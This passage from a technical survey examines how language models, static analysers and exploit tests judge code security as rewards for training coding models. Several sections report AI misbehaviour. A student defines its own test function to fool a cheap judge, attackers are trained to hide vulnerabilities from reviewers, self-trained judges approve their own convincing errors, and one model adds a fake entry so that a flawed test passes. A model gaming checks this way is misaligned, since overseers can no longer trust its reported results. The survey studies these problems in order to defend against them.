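Lunghi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether analysers can guide a model while it writes code. Their method runs Semgrep after each line. When Semgrep raises an alert, the method deletes the flagged code, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. The method does not train the model, but the results show what a model writes when its code has to pass an analyser's checks.

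The approach worked best with DeepSeek on RiskyPy, where the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the same model to criticise and revise its own code, without any analyser, raised the share to 63.5%. Neither Qwen model improved significantly. When Semgrep flagged `eval`, DeepSeek fixed the program in 21 of 33 cases and never broke it. Qwen2.5-72B fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23, because removing `eval` usually means restructuring the code around it. Qwen2.5-72B did better when it only had to swap one XML parser for another. A student in training may have the same problem. If it can't write a working alternative to the flagged construct, none of its rollouts will contain one for it to learn from.

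Progress also looked much greater when the analysers measured it. Across four analyser-guided methods and three models, the share of RiskyPy programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and were secure by the independent judgement rose significantly in only 2. This is a strong reason to distrust improvements that only an analyser has confirmed, including the "clean" scores in REAL.

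Some alerts contradicted the task. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to give the task priority, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the server unreachable. With REAL's reward and equal weights, the student would have no reason to prefer a working server that triggers this rule to an unreachable one, because both would score 0.5, the first for its tests and the second for security.

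### Running the attack

An exploit test avoids most false alarms because it reports a vulnerability only when an attack succeeds, regardless of how the code looks. It starts the program, sends it a malicious input, and checks for a forbidden result, such as another customer's invoice in the reply. If the attack fails, the program is safe from that attack but may still be vulnerable to others.

This changes the arithmetic of the reward gap. For a test that never rejects secure code, the false-alarm rate $a$ is 0, so the gap for any weakness is

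$$J = 1 - p$$

where $p$ is the share of vulnerable programs that survive the test. This can't be negative. The judge that was blind to ownership had a negative gap for that weakness, but an exploit test with the same blind spot has a gap of 0. It doesn't favour the vulnerable program over the secure one, although GRPO may still drift towards whichever of the two is more common.

A server that doesn't respond can pass an exploit test, because nobody can break into it. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, one repair method reduced the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications that were exploitable from 32.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share that worked from 65.9% to 2.4%. An exploit test is useful as a reward only if the program must also pass functional tests.

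Yao and colleagues could compare the two kinds of judge directly because their datasets include security unit tests as well as functional ones. They trained one 7-billion-parameter student with their analyser and another with the security tests. On SecCodePLT+, 82.9% of the analyser-trained student's programs were clean and 75.6% worked, compared with 47.0% and 63.4% for the test-trained student. On SafeSQL the difference was much smaller. But the analyser again decided which programs were clean, which favours the student trained with it. Running the security tests on both students' programs would have made the comparison fairer, but Yao and colleagues report no such scores. The difference in working code is harder to explain this way. The security tests may cover too little to be a good reward.

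### An attacker that must prove its exploit

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) base every reward in *Peer Pressure* on execution. They train two groups of models against each other. The attackers change a real application's code to complete a development task while hiding a vulnerability, and the defenders review the changes. The defenders therefore learn to judge code rather than write it.

The researchers first weakened chosen places in the applications' code and ran an existing attack script for each type of weakness. They kept a place only if the script succeeded against the weakened version and failed against the original. The larger of their two collections has 186 such places in seven applications. Of these, 78 involve business logic, meaning the application's own rules about who may do what, and pattern rules can't express flaws of this kind.

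An attacker's change must apply cleanly, build, pass the tests and complete the task. It must also match its assigned label. A "vulnerable" change needs an exploit that works, and a "clean" change must leave every attack failing. The reward is

$$R = F \cdot (1 - q)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the change meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the average confidence that four defenders place in the correct label. When defenders must also locate the flaw, a wrong location lowers $q$. An attacker therefore earns nothing for code that merely looks dangerous. It earns the most for a real vulnerability that the defenders miss, or for a harmless change that they flag.

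A static data-flow check also labels the type of weakness, but only for reporting. Pahwa and colleagues keep it out of the reward so that neither side can learn to pass an analyser's checks.

The trained 7-billion-parameter reviewer reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8% on four applications it had not seen during training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of vulnerable changes caught and the share of clean changes cleared, so chance is 50%. A score of 64.8% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.30. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points lower, a reward gap of about 0.21, and a reviewer trained on labelled security data scored 5.5 points lower. Labels from working exploits produced a better judge than the alternatives, but it still lets many vulnerable changes through or rejects many clean ones.

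The same conditions could reward a student for writing secure code, since an attacker assigned a clean change already has to write code that works and withstands attack. This reward would rest on weaker evidence than the reward for a vulnerable change, which requires a successful attack that proves the flaw exists. A clean change is rewarded when the available attacks fail, but it may still introduce a flaw that none of them exploits.

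### The exploit as a counterexample

A successful attack also provides more information than a score of 0. It gives a concrete input that leads to a forbidden result, which disproves the claim that the program is secure. Pahwa and colleagues record each exploit's path from where the request enters the application to the operation that does the damage. When the task covers a whole repository, defenders earn part of their reward for naming these locations.

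SRCode's teacher has to get similar information by reading the code when it lists the tokens that make a program secure, whereas a recorded attack path doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But when the flaw is a missing check, the path shows only where the attack passed through, and the programmer or the student still has to work out where the check belongs.

A developer could also show the student the attack and ask for a corrected program. The experiments with Semgrep alerts suggest that this would help a capable student more than a weak one. It should do less harm than an analyser's alert, because the student would be responding to a demonstrated failure rather than a suspicious pattern. None of the three training systems (REAL, PurpCode and SecureCodeRL) tries this.

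### Both kinds of checker on the invoice handler

Ana owns invoice 1041, and someone else owns invoice 1042. The table shows the results of applying the rules above and two attacks to the three versions of the handler.

| Check | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule for joined SQL | flagged | clear | clear |
| Data tracing, with `number` as a source | flagged | clear | clear |
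| Data tracing, without `number` as a source | clear | clear | clear |
| Ana sends `' OR number = '1042` | attack succeeds | attack fails | attack fails |
| Ana requests 1042 | attack fails | attack succeeds | attack fails |

Each attack succeeds against only one version. Ana's plain request for 1042 fails against Version A because it checks the owner, despite its injection flaw. Her injection fails against Version B because the database searches for an invoice whose number is that whole string. If the student's code is tested with both attacks, only Version C earns a reward. With the injection attack alone, Versions B and C earn the same reward, and neither kind of analyser distinguishes between them either.

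How the attack enters the reward matters too. In REAL, Version B earns the maximum if the unit tests are the two obvious ones. If a developer adds the ownership attack as a third test, and the analyser and the tests have equal weight, Version B gets 0.5 from the analyser and two thirds of 0.5 from the tests, or 0.83 in total, while Version C gets 1. With 20 functional tests instead of two, Version B would pass 20 of 21 tests and get 0.976. Adding functional tests therefore shrinks the penalty for a security failure. This doesn't happen if resisting the attack is a condition for earning any reward, like the conditions in *Peer Pressure*.

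### Who writes the attacks

The main obstacle to judging code by attacking it is a shortage of tests. An analyser's rules apply to any program in the right language, so PurpCode could use CodeGuru on tens of thousands of prompts. An attack needs a running application, realistic data and a definition of the forbidden result. The part of BaxBench that Lunghi and colleagues used has 84 tasks, and SecEvalPlus has 140, while SecCoderX trained its students on 24,000. Running attacks is also slow. In *Peer Pressure*, the checks limited training speed more than the GPUs did.

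A language model could write the attacks, which would bring back some dependence on a teacher, but less than before, because running an attack shows whether it works. If the model wrongly judges Version C vulnerable to injection, its attack will fail and the student won't lose reward. But if the model never writes an attack that requests another customer's invoice, running its other attacks won't reveal the omission. A teacher that overlooks ownership when it reads code will probably also overlook it when it writes attacks. Adding an analyser's rules wouldn't fill this gap, since the analysers described here miss the same flaw.

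Whether a successful request counts as an attack depends on what someone has decided to forbid. If the records were public, Ana's request should succeed, and a test that treated it as an attack would reject correct code, raising the false-alarm rate above zero. Running the program can show only that Ana received the record, so the task description has to specify whether she was allowed to.

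## Combining several judges

Language models flag a lot of secure code as vulnerable, static analysers miss flaws that have no recognisable pattern, and exploit tests find only the weaknesses that someone has written an attack for. A combination of judges can be more accurate than any one of them, but adding judges doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to combine three judges

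Suppose three judges each pass 20% of vulnerable programs and flag 20% of secure ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong when two or three of them err:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The vote therefore cuts both kinds of error from 20% to 10.4%. A veto rule, which rejects a program if any judge objects, passes a vulnerable program only when all three miss the flaw, which happens 0.8% of the time. But all three must also pass a secure program, so false alarms rise to 48.8%. Developers could instead use the share of judges that pass a program as its reward.

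The best rule depends on which judges can detect the weakness. The table gives each rule's reward gap for a missing ownership check, the flaw in Version B of the invoice handler. A judge that can't detect the flaw always passes code that contains it.

| Rule | All three judges can detect it | Only one can | None can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Veto by any judge | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.49 |
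| Average of the verdicts | 0.60 | 0.07 | −0.20 |

When all three judges can detect the flaw, majority voting is clearly the best rule, and the veto is worse than a single judge, whose gap is 0.60. When only one judge can detect it, the other two outvote it under majority rule, and the student learns to leave the check out. Under the veto, that one judge can reject the code by itself, so the student can still learn from it. When no judge can detect the flaw, every rule has a negative gap, and the veto's is the worst because it adds the most false alarms on secure code.

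### How often language models make the same mistakes

In practice, the judges' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula that reduced eight correlated verdicts in a GRPO group to 1.7 independent ones makes these nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Across four datasets, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

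More capable judges seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Frontier models from different providers had about the same correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40), so using different companies' models didn't help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more errors, although in that study models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers.

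The errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But majority accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three strongest models reached 93.3% without the others. Judges with different errors are useful only if they are also fairly accurate.

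Shared errors weaken a veto more than a majority vote. Suppose again that each of three judges errs 20% of the time, but half of those errors fall on the same programs for all three. The correlation is then 0.44, similar to what Hossain and colleagues measured among frontier models. The majority's error rate rises only from 10.4% to 13.1%, but the veto's false-pass rate rises from 0.8% to 10.1% because all three judges now miss about a tenth of the vulnerable programs. Adding more judges that miss the same programs wouldn't lower that rate.

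### Overlap on code security

Studies disagree on whether different models miss the same vulnerabilities. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that models often miss vulnerable functions that others catch. *QuiLL* (2025) reports that models largely detect and correctly explain the same vulnerabilities, and that no model could explain several of the remaining ones. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, all the models, including the specialised one, failed on some of the same samples and raised false alarms on some of the same harmless ones.

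The most detailed comparison, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 search code for real vulnerabilities from Airbnb that they hadn't been told about. In three cases, GPT-5.5 read a file that loads YAML, a text format for data, in a way that lets an attacker run code, and reported nothing. Sonnet found this flaw reliably. But when a proposed change let callers bypass authorisation, Sonnet described the code only as an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 found that any unauthenticated caller could perform a privileged operation for any user. Letting either model reject code would have stopped both flaws. The study counts only known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure how much secure code this rule would also reject.

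Voting helps little when the judges barely distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad, 2025) combined the verdicts of ten older open models on pairs of vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel. With a threshold of 70% agreement, the ensemble flagged 179 vulnerable versions and cleared 136 patched ones. One model correctly flagged 286 vulnerable versions, so there were at least 286 pairs and the ensemble's reward gap was at most 0.10. Gemma 2 27B gave more correct verdicts on its own (320 against 315). In one example, only two of the ten models recognised the vulnerable version, so any threshold above two votes would have missed it.

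Judges can also differ in their input. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) trained one small classifier on C and C++ source code, one on the code's syntax trees and one on graphs of the order in which its statements can run. The source-code classifier was the most accurate, at 73%. A majority vote of the three reached 75%, and a rule that also let the source-code classifier flag a program on its own reached 78%.

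The rule flags everything the source-code classifier flags and more, so it can't raise fewer false alarms on the same programs. Yet the precision and recall published for that last result imply that the rule lowered false alarms from about 29% to 24%. The figures may be averages over the vulnerable and secure classes, which would resolve the contradiction, but Grasso and colleagues don't say so.

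### When judges agree too readily

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a veto with judges that approve too much. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

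A majority vote did no better, rejecting only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four of the fourteen judges were enough to reject, the figure rose to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so it might not carry over to other data. A lower threshold would reject more of both the invalid and the valid feedback. Even if one judge were enough to reject, the panel would still accept 26% of the invalid feedback (about 29% according to a figure caption), because none of the fourteen judges rejected it.

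The goal was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The majority vote's largest error on any of the six models was 14.8 percentage points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing the data reduced this to 4.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. A regression that estimated each judge's error rates from five labelled sets of feedback reduced the error on the sixth to 1.2 points. However, the regression corrects an average across many answers, so it doesn't provide the verdict on each answer that a reward requires.

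The best rule for estimating an average may not be the best reward either. The panel was less useful as a reward than its strictest judge alone. That judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of fourteen, and it rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback. If it alone rewarded a student learning to write feedback, the reward gap between valid and invalid feedback would be 0.37, compared with 0.26 under the veto and at most 0.19 under the majority.

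Security judges usually have the opposite bias. GPT-5.2 flagged 84% of the patched functions in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test. If it could veto a program on its own, the combined judge would reject at least that share of such code. Requiring a second judge to agree would reduce false alarms but miss any flaw that only one judge detects. Limiting each judge's veto to the weaknesses on which it rarely raises false alarms might work better, but would require labelled data for each weakness.

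### A language model that reads the results of an attack

Judges can also work in sequence. For example, a program can run an attack, and a language model can then read the logs and decide what they prove. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to grade attempts at triggering known vulnerabilities in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. The program runs each attempt on the vulnerable version, the officially patched version, and the latest version. The language model receives the logs from all three runs, along with the expected type of error and the affected source files.

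They compared this judge with two fixed rules. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on the Linux kernel, where the model triggered the intended vulnerability in 106 cases.

| Grader | Successes credited | Wrongly credited | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash on the vulnerable version | 116 | 10 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, clean exit after it | 52 | 2 | 56 |
| Language model reading all three runs | 102 | 3 | 7 |

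The any-crash rule also credits crashes caused by unrelated bugs. The stricter rule fails when the patched version doesn't exit cleanly. In one kernel case, the attempt triggered the right bug, but the patched version still crashed because of a related bug. The language model could tell from the logs which bug caused each crash.

Across all the models and targets, 99.1% of the successes the judge credited were real, and it found 97.2% of the real ones. It made no mistakes on the browser engines, where crash reports usually include the exact file and line. The ground truth comes from a manual review that also corrected the judge's verdicts, so the reviewers may have been inclined to agree with it.

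This judge had an easier task than a teacher reading a student's program, because it was given the vulnerability to look for. A similar judge could still be useful for the invoice handler. Someone would have to think of having Ana request invoice 1042, but the judge could then check whether the response contains someone else's invoice, an error page or Ana's own data, without a fixed rule for every possible format.

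### Auditing a chosen sample

A strong judge may take too many resources to run on every rollout. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) score all rollouts with a weaker judge that needs fewer resources, then use a strong judge to check some of those that pass. In their main experiment, the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved programming exercises. It could cheat by defining its own test function, which the weaker judge would then run. The strong judge ran the real tests. A program that passes the weaker judge and fails the strong one is called a *hack*.

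At each step, the method sorts the GRPO groups by how many of their programs pass the cheap judge. Starting with the group that has the fewest passes, it audits every passing program in each group until it has checked 33% of the passing programs in the batch. It starts with low-pass groups because hacks there have the largest advantages. In a group of 16, a hack gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only program to pass, but 0.56 if it is one of 12 that pass.

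A hack that the audit catches receives a lower reward than an ordinary failure. If a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, the hack gets $2b - a$, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In this experiment a pass earns 3.5 and a failure earns 0.5, so a caught hack gets −2.5. If it earned 0.5 like any other failure, every sample in a group whose only passes were hacks would get the same reward, and the student would learn nothing from that group. With the lower reward, the hacks in such a group get negative advantages and become less likely.

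At the start, 24% of the student's programs were hacks. Without audits, the share rose to 53% by the last ten of 40 training steps. Auditing the groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget, left it at 36% to 52% in three runs. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first reduced it almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. This also needed only about half as many audits, because the budget is a share of the passing programs, and fewer programs passed as the hacks disappeared. A budget of 20% was also enough, but with 10%, at least 40% of the programs were still hacks at the end.

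The audits removed the cheating but had no detectable effect on how many new exercises the student solved. A second experiment used arithmetic puzzles and a budget of 28%, and the method again almost eliminated hacks. The student's accuracy on new puzzles stayed within about two points of what a student reached when all its passing answers were audited.

### Audits for a security blind spot

The method might need changes before it could correct a security judge. In the earlier example, the group has three copies of Version A (injection), four of Version B (no ownership check) and one of Version C (secure), and the cheap judge doesn't detect missing ownership checks. If a perfect judge audits the five passing programs and the rewards for pass and fail are 1 and 0, each copy of Version B gets a reward of −1. The advantages are then −0.90 for Version B, +1.98 for Version C and +0.54 for Version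 A. Training would make Version A more likely despite its injection flaw, because its reward is above the group's average. This should stop when Version B becomes rare, and it wouldn't happen at all if programs that failed the audit got 0 instead of −1.

The order of the audits is a bigger problem. Once the student has learned to avoid injection, every handler passes the blind judge, and the method audits groups like that last. Yet an audit would be very useful if seven of the eight handlers lack the ownership check, because it would single out the one that has it. Li and colleagues point out that their order relies on a large share of the hacks being in groups where few programs pass. When they gave caught hacks the same reward as ordinary failures, hacking spread to groups where most programs passed, and the groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than randomly chosen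 groups. For a blind spot that affects most of a student's programs, it would probably be better to reserve some audits for groups where every program passes.

Li and colleagues also assume that the costly judge is reliable, and warn that training would push the student towards any flaws that judge misses. If a cheap and a costly language model both overlook ownership, the costly model's audits will confirm the cheap model's mistakes.

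### Combinations already used in security training

None of these studies used its method to reward a student for writing secure code. The voting studies and *SEC-bench Pro* only evaluate judges, and the audit experiments trained students on programming exercises and puzzles. REAL and PurpCode combine judges in training, but only one judge checks any given program for vulnerabilities, so no second judge can correct its mistakes.

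*Peer Pressure* comes closest to using a panel, since four models review each code change. But working exploits, not the reviewers' votes, determine whether the change is labeled vulnerable, so the reviewers can still learn from their mistake when all four miss a flaw.

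## Letting the student judge its own code

A student that could judge its own code would not need a teacher. But a model that doesn't know about a weakness can't avoid it or spot it. If the student never considers who owns an invoice, it will write code that doesn't check ownership and then approve it. However, models often recognise flaws in code they wrote, so asking the student to review its code could draw out knowledge it didn't use while writing.

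### Flaws that models write and then recognise

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tested this by returning insecure programs to the models that had written them. Five models wrote code for 50 tasks, and a solver, which searches for inputs that satisfy a formula, proved 90 of the programs vulnerable. When asked to review the programs' security, the models identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable (one review timed out). The rate ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large.

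However, all 89 programs were vulnerable, so the experiment measures only recall, and many judges with high recall also flag most secure code. The labels come from a tool made by the company that Blain and Noiseux founded. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), two older models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught 92% of the vulnerabilities in their own code, but that paper also measures only recall.

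*SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, compares models' knowledge of secure coding with how often their programs both work and resist attack. It reports that the knowledge score was higher in all 18 comparisons, although its test statistic implies that the knowledge score was slightly lower in one. The size of the difference means little, because programs that don't work lower the second score whether or not they are secure. But models that knew more also tended to write more secure code (rank correlation 0.75), which gives the objection some support too.

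### Two reviewers reading the same program

Three recent systems use a model's ability to review or repair code without changing its parameters. They act only when someone uses the model.

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, have a model write several programs for one task and then pick the one most likely to be secure. A reviewer model receives each program with two different prompts. One asks it to revise the code for security, the other for readability and style, and both tell it to leave the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The reviewer doesn't actually write a revision. SPLASH only measures how likely it would be to reproduce each token $c_t$ of the program, and takes the difference:

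$$d_t = \log p_{\text{style}}(c_t) - \log p_{\text{security}}(c_t)$$

Rahman and colleagues call this *audit pressure*. In their example, a program passes a user's expression to `eval`. At one token in that code, the reviewer gives the program's own continuation a probability of 51% under the style prompt and less than 1% under the security prompt, so the pressure is at least 3.9. The pressure is close to zero where both prompts lead the reviewer to copy the code.

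SPLASH adds up the positive values in each statement and scores the program by its worst statement. Adding up the values over the whole program would penalise long programs, and secure programs are often longer because they contain more checks. SPLASH removes comments before scoring, so a student couldn't improve its score by adding a comment such as "input validated by the caller".

When the code lacks a check, the pressure appears where the reviewer would have added it. In Version B of the invoice handler, that might be the quotation mark that ends the query, because a reviewer that accounted for ownership would continue the query with `AND owner = ?`. If the reviewer doesn't account for ownership, there is no pressure at that point.

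In a test on 120 sets of programs, each with at least one secure and one insecure working program, SPLASH picked a secure program 77% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53% for a random pick. The confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol also had to name vulnerable lines, which may have lowered its result because that format gives no graded score for ranking programs.

In the 77% result, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reviewed all the code, which other models had written. It did almost as well (75%) when Rahman and colleagues simply asked it whether each program contained a vulnerability. When the models reviewed their own programs, the figure on this sample was 70%. The next table gives the percentage of secure picks for some of the models on the full set of tasks.

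| Model that wrote the programs | Random pick | Reviewed by itself | Reviewed by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 56 | 50 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53 | 76 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 51 | 64 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 74 | 77 |
| All 11 open models | 53 | 64 | 74 |

The smallest model couldn't distinguish its secure programs from its insecure ones, although the larger reviewer easily could. The objection therefore seems most serious for small models, and many of the students in security training are small.

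Picking the best attempt also requires at least one secure attempt. For 86% of the insecure programs that worked, the same model's other attempts at the task with the same settings were all insecure too. A GRPO group like that would teach the student nothing about security even with a perfect judge. (The models made only three attempts per setting, so larger groups would contain a secure program more often.)

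SPLASH is much weaker at judging programs across different tasks. It caught 32% of insecure programs at a threshold that flagged 12% of secure ones, a reward gap of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 21% at the same false-alarm rate. This weakness may matter less in training because GRPO only compares programs written for the same prompt. Audit pressure also scores each token, as the teacher does in SRCode. But Rahman and colleagues didn't use it as a reward, and a student trained on it might learn to write insecure code that the reviewer is likely to copy.

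### Warnings during the reasoning

Reasoning models usually draft their code before they give a final answer. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks these drafts with Semgrep rules as the model writes them. It applies some rules after each statement and others, such as those that trace data, when a function or code block ends. If a rule fires, SecReason interrupts the model and inserts a warning that names the weakness, quotes the code and suggests a fix. The model then continues from that point.

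So the model repairs its own code, but the code is judged by fixed rules. Han and colleagues also tested a simpler method that relies on the model's own judgement. They told the model that its code would run in production and instructed it to re-read its draft and fix any weaknesses before finishing.

The table combines their results for two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on CWEval and SecCodeBench, another benchmark with functional tests and working attacks. Each row covers 765 runs, and the figures are percentages.

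| What the model received | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 9.8 | 84.8 | 5.4 |
| Instruction to review its draft | 60.4 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
| The same, with guidance on the task's actual weakness | 76.7 | 4.7 | 18.6 |
| Warnings from Semgrep's official rules | 25.5 | 60.3 | 14.2 |
| Warnings from rules fitted to these tasks | 84.3 | 1.3 | 14.4 |

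The first row is low because Han and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model had written insecure code at least once in five attempts. Even so, the second row is strong evidence that these models had more security knowledge than their ordinary code showed. Reviewing their own drafts helped them far more than warnings from the official rules, which missed most of the flaws.

Han and colleagues read the reasoning from all 187 runs in which a model reviewed its draft and still delivered insecure code. In 72% of them, the model identified the potential vulnerability but decided that the task didn't ask for a defence or that another layer would handle it, or wrote an incomplete fix. In the other 28%, it missed the flaw. These models therefore delivered insecure code more often because they didn't act on a correct judgement than because they misjudged the code. A reward could help with that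 by penalizing them for delivering the insecure version.

The last row of the table shows what the models can repair when detection is almost perfect. A language model wrote the detection rules for that row from insecure programs that the two models had produced for the same tasks. Rules written from half of the tasks caught 97% of the flaws in that half and 7% in the other half. That row therefore gives little evidence of how SecReason would do on new tasks.

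The model's own judgement also helps it reject false alarms. Han and colleagues deliberately made some rules flag secure code. When the warning came during the reasoning, the models explicitly rejected it in 45% of the examined runs, and in another 38% they checked the suggested fix against their plan before acting. When a similar warning came as a new instruction after the program was finished, the models accepted it 75% of the time.

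### Tests that the model writes before its code

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, from October 2026, describes SecGent, which gives the model more outside help. SecGent works in four steps:

1. It searches the CWE catalogue for the five weaknesses most relevant to the task. To improve the search, Qwen3.8-27B first imagines an insecure solution and explains what is wrong with it.
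2. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists.
3. A coding agent receives the task and the five weaknesses, but not the tests, and writes the program.
4. If the program fails a test, the coding agent sees the error and attempts a repair, at most twice. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that failed before and doesn't fail one that passed.

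The table gives the percentage of programs that passed both the functional and the security tests in CWEval, which are separate from the tests SecGent writes. In the middle column, a second agent reviews the program without any security material or tests.

| Model | Task only | Reviewed by a second agent | SecGent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 49.9 | 64.2 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.6 | 62.5 | 79.7 |
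| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.6 | 53.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6 | 56.5 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 92.1 |

SecGent had the best score for every model, but most of the gain came before the code was tested. Without the repair step, Gemma already scored 72.3%, Qwen3-Coder 65.0% and Sonnet 89.4%. The list of likely weaknesses seems to account for most of the gain, which fits the earlier finding that models write safer code when the prompt names the weakness.

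The self-written tests mainly caught ordinary bugs. Across the five models, repairs made 71 more programs pass both of CWEval's tests, and 66 of those programs had not worked before. Of the 58 programs that became secure, 48 also started working.

Repairs also broke 11 programs that had passed both of CWEval's tests, mostly because a self-written test was wrong or incomplete. One test for a function that lists a directory's contents required the directory's own name to appear in the list. The model changed its correct program to add a fake entry. This affected only one program, but a training reward based on that test would have reinforced adding fake entries.

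### Training on the model's own verdicts

Self-rewarding training, which became well known through a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, changes the model's parameters. The model answers prompts, scores its own answers and then learns to prefer those it scored highly. Repeating the process could improve both the answers and the scoring, or it could reinforce the model's mistakes.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this on school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Its initial accuracy was only 20.9% because the answer format discouraged step-by-step reasoning.

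After training, the model approved 93.8% of its own answers, up from 71.6%, but its accuracy was 20.2%. In a separate run of five rounds, the approval rate stayed around 90% and accuracy barely changed. So errors became more convincing without becoming more common over the rounds. When Zhou used the correct answers as the reward instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's approval rate did not inflate.

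The model's reward gap as a judge started at 0.31, which would be enough for steady progress if the model's errors were random. After one round of training, the gap had fallen to 0.06 because the model now accepted 91% of its own wrong answers.

Other judges also had trouble with the new answers. The gap for a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 0.38 to 0.17. A panel of models from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though approval had to be unanimous. Self-training had produced errors that convince language models in general, so replacing the judge afterwards would not have fixed the problem.

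Much less went wrong when the model could reason and started with an accuracy of 76% to 88%, with its approval rate exceeding its accuracy by only 9 to 13 percentage points. It gave fewer wrong answers, so there was less to exploit. In code security there is often plenty to exploit, since 24% to 60% of the working programs from Rahman and colleagues' open models were insecure.

By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that self-evaluation first improved a model's reasoning. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for only 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. For code, working exploits could serve as the correct answers on some of the tasks, as they do for the attackers and defenders in *Peer Pressure*.

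*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for repeating the process over several rounds, proving that a single round can't reliably improve a model that spreads its probability over many answers. But models often have the opposite problem with insecure code, which they tend to write confidently and repeatedly.

### Solving the task before judging it

Zhou found a way to make the judge accept fewer wrong answers without needing the correct ones. The judge must commit to its own answer before using the student's, and it accepts the student's answer only if the two match. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Just telling it to recompute the answer didn't help.

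A wrong answer now passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If the judge solves a share $s$ of the problems that the student got wrong, its false-pass rate $p$ on them can be no higher than its own failure rate:

$$p \le 1 - s$$

In this experiment the limit was 0.07, so the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the student had failed. The judge and the student were the same model, but presumably the model could reason when judging, while the answer format had kept it from reasoning as the student.

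This remedy would probably work less well for security. Two secure programs can look completely different, so the judge can't just check whether they match. And if a model omits the ownership check every time it writes an invoice handler, its own answer will lack the check too. For that flaw $s$ is 0, so the formula allows a false-pass rate of 1. SecGent applies the same idea in a form that suits programs better, by writing the security test before the code. But the model must still think of an attack in which Ana requests someone else's invoice.

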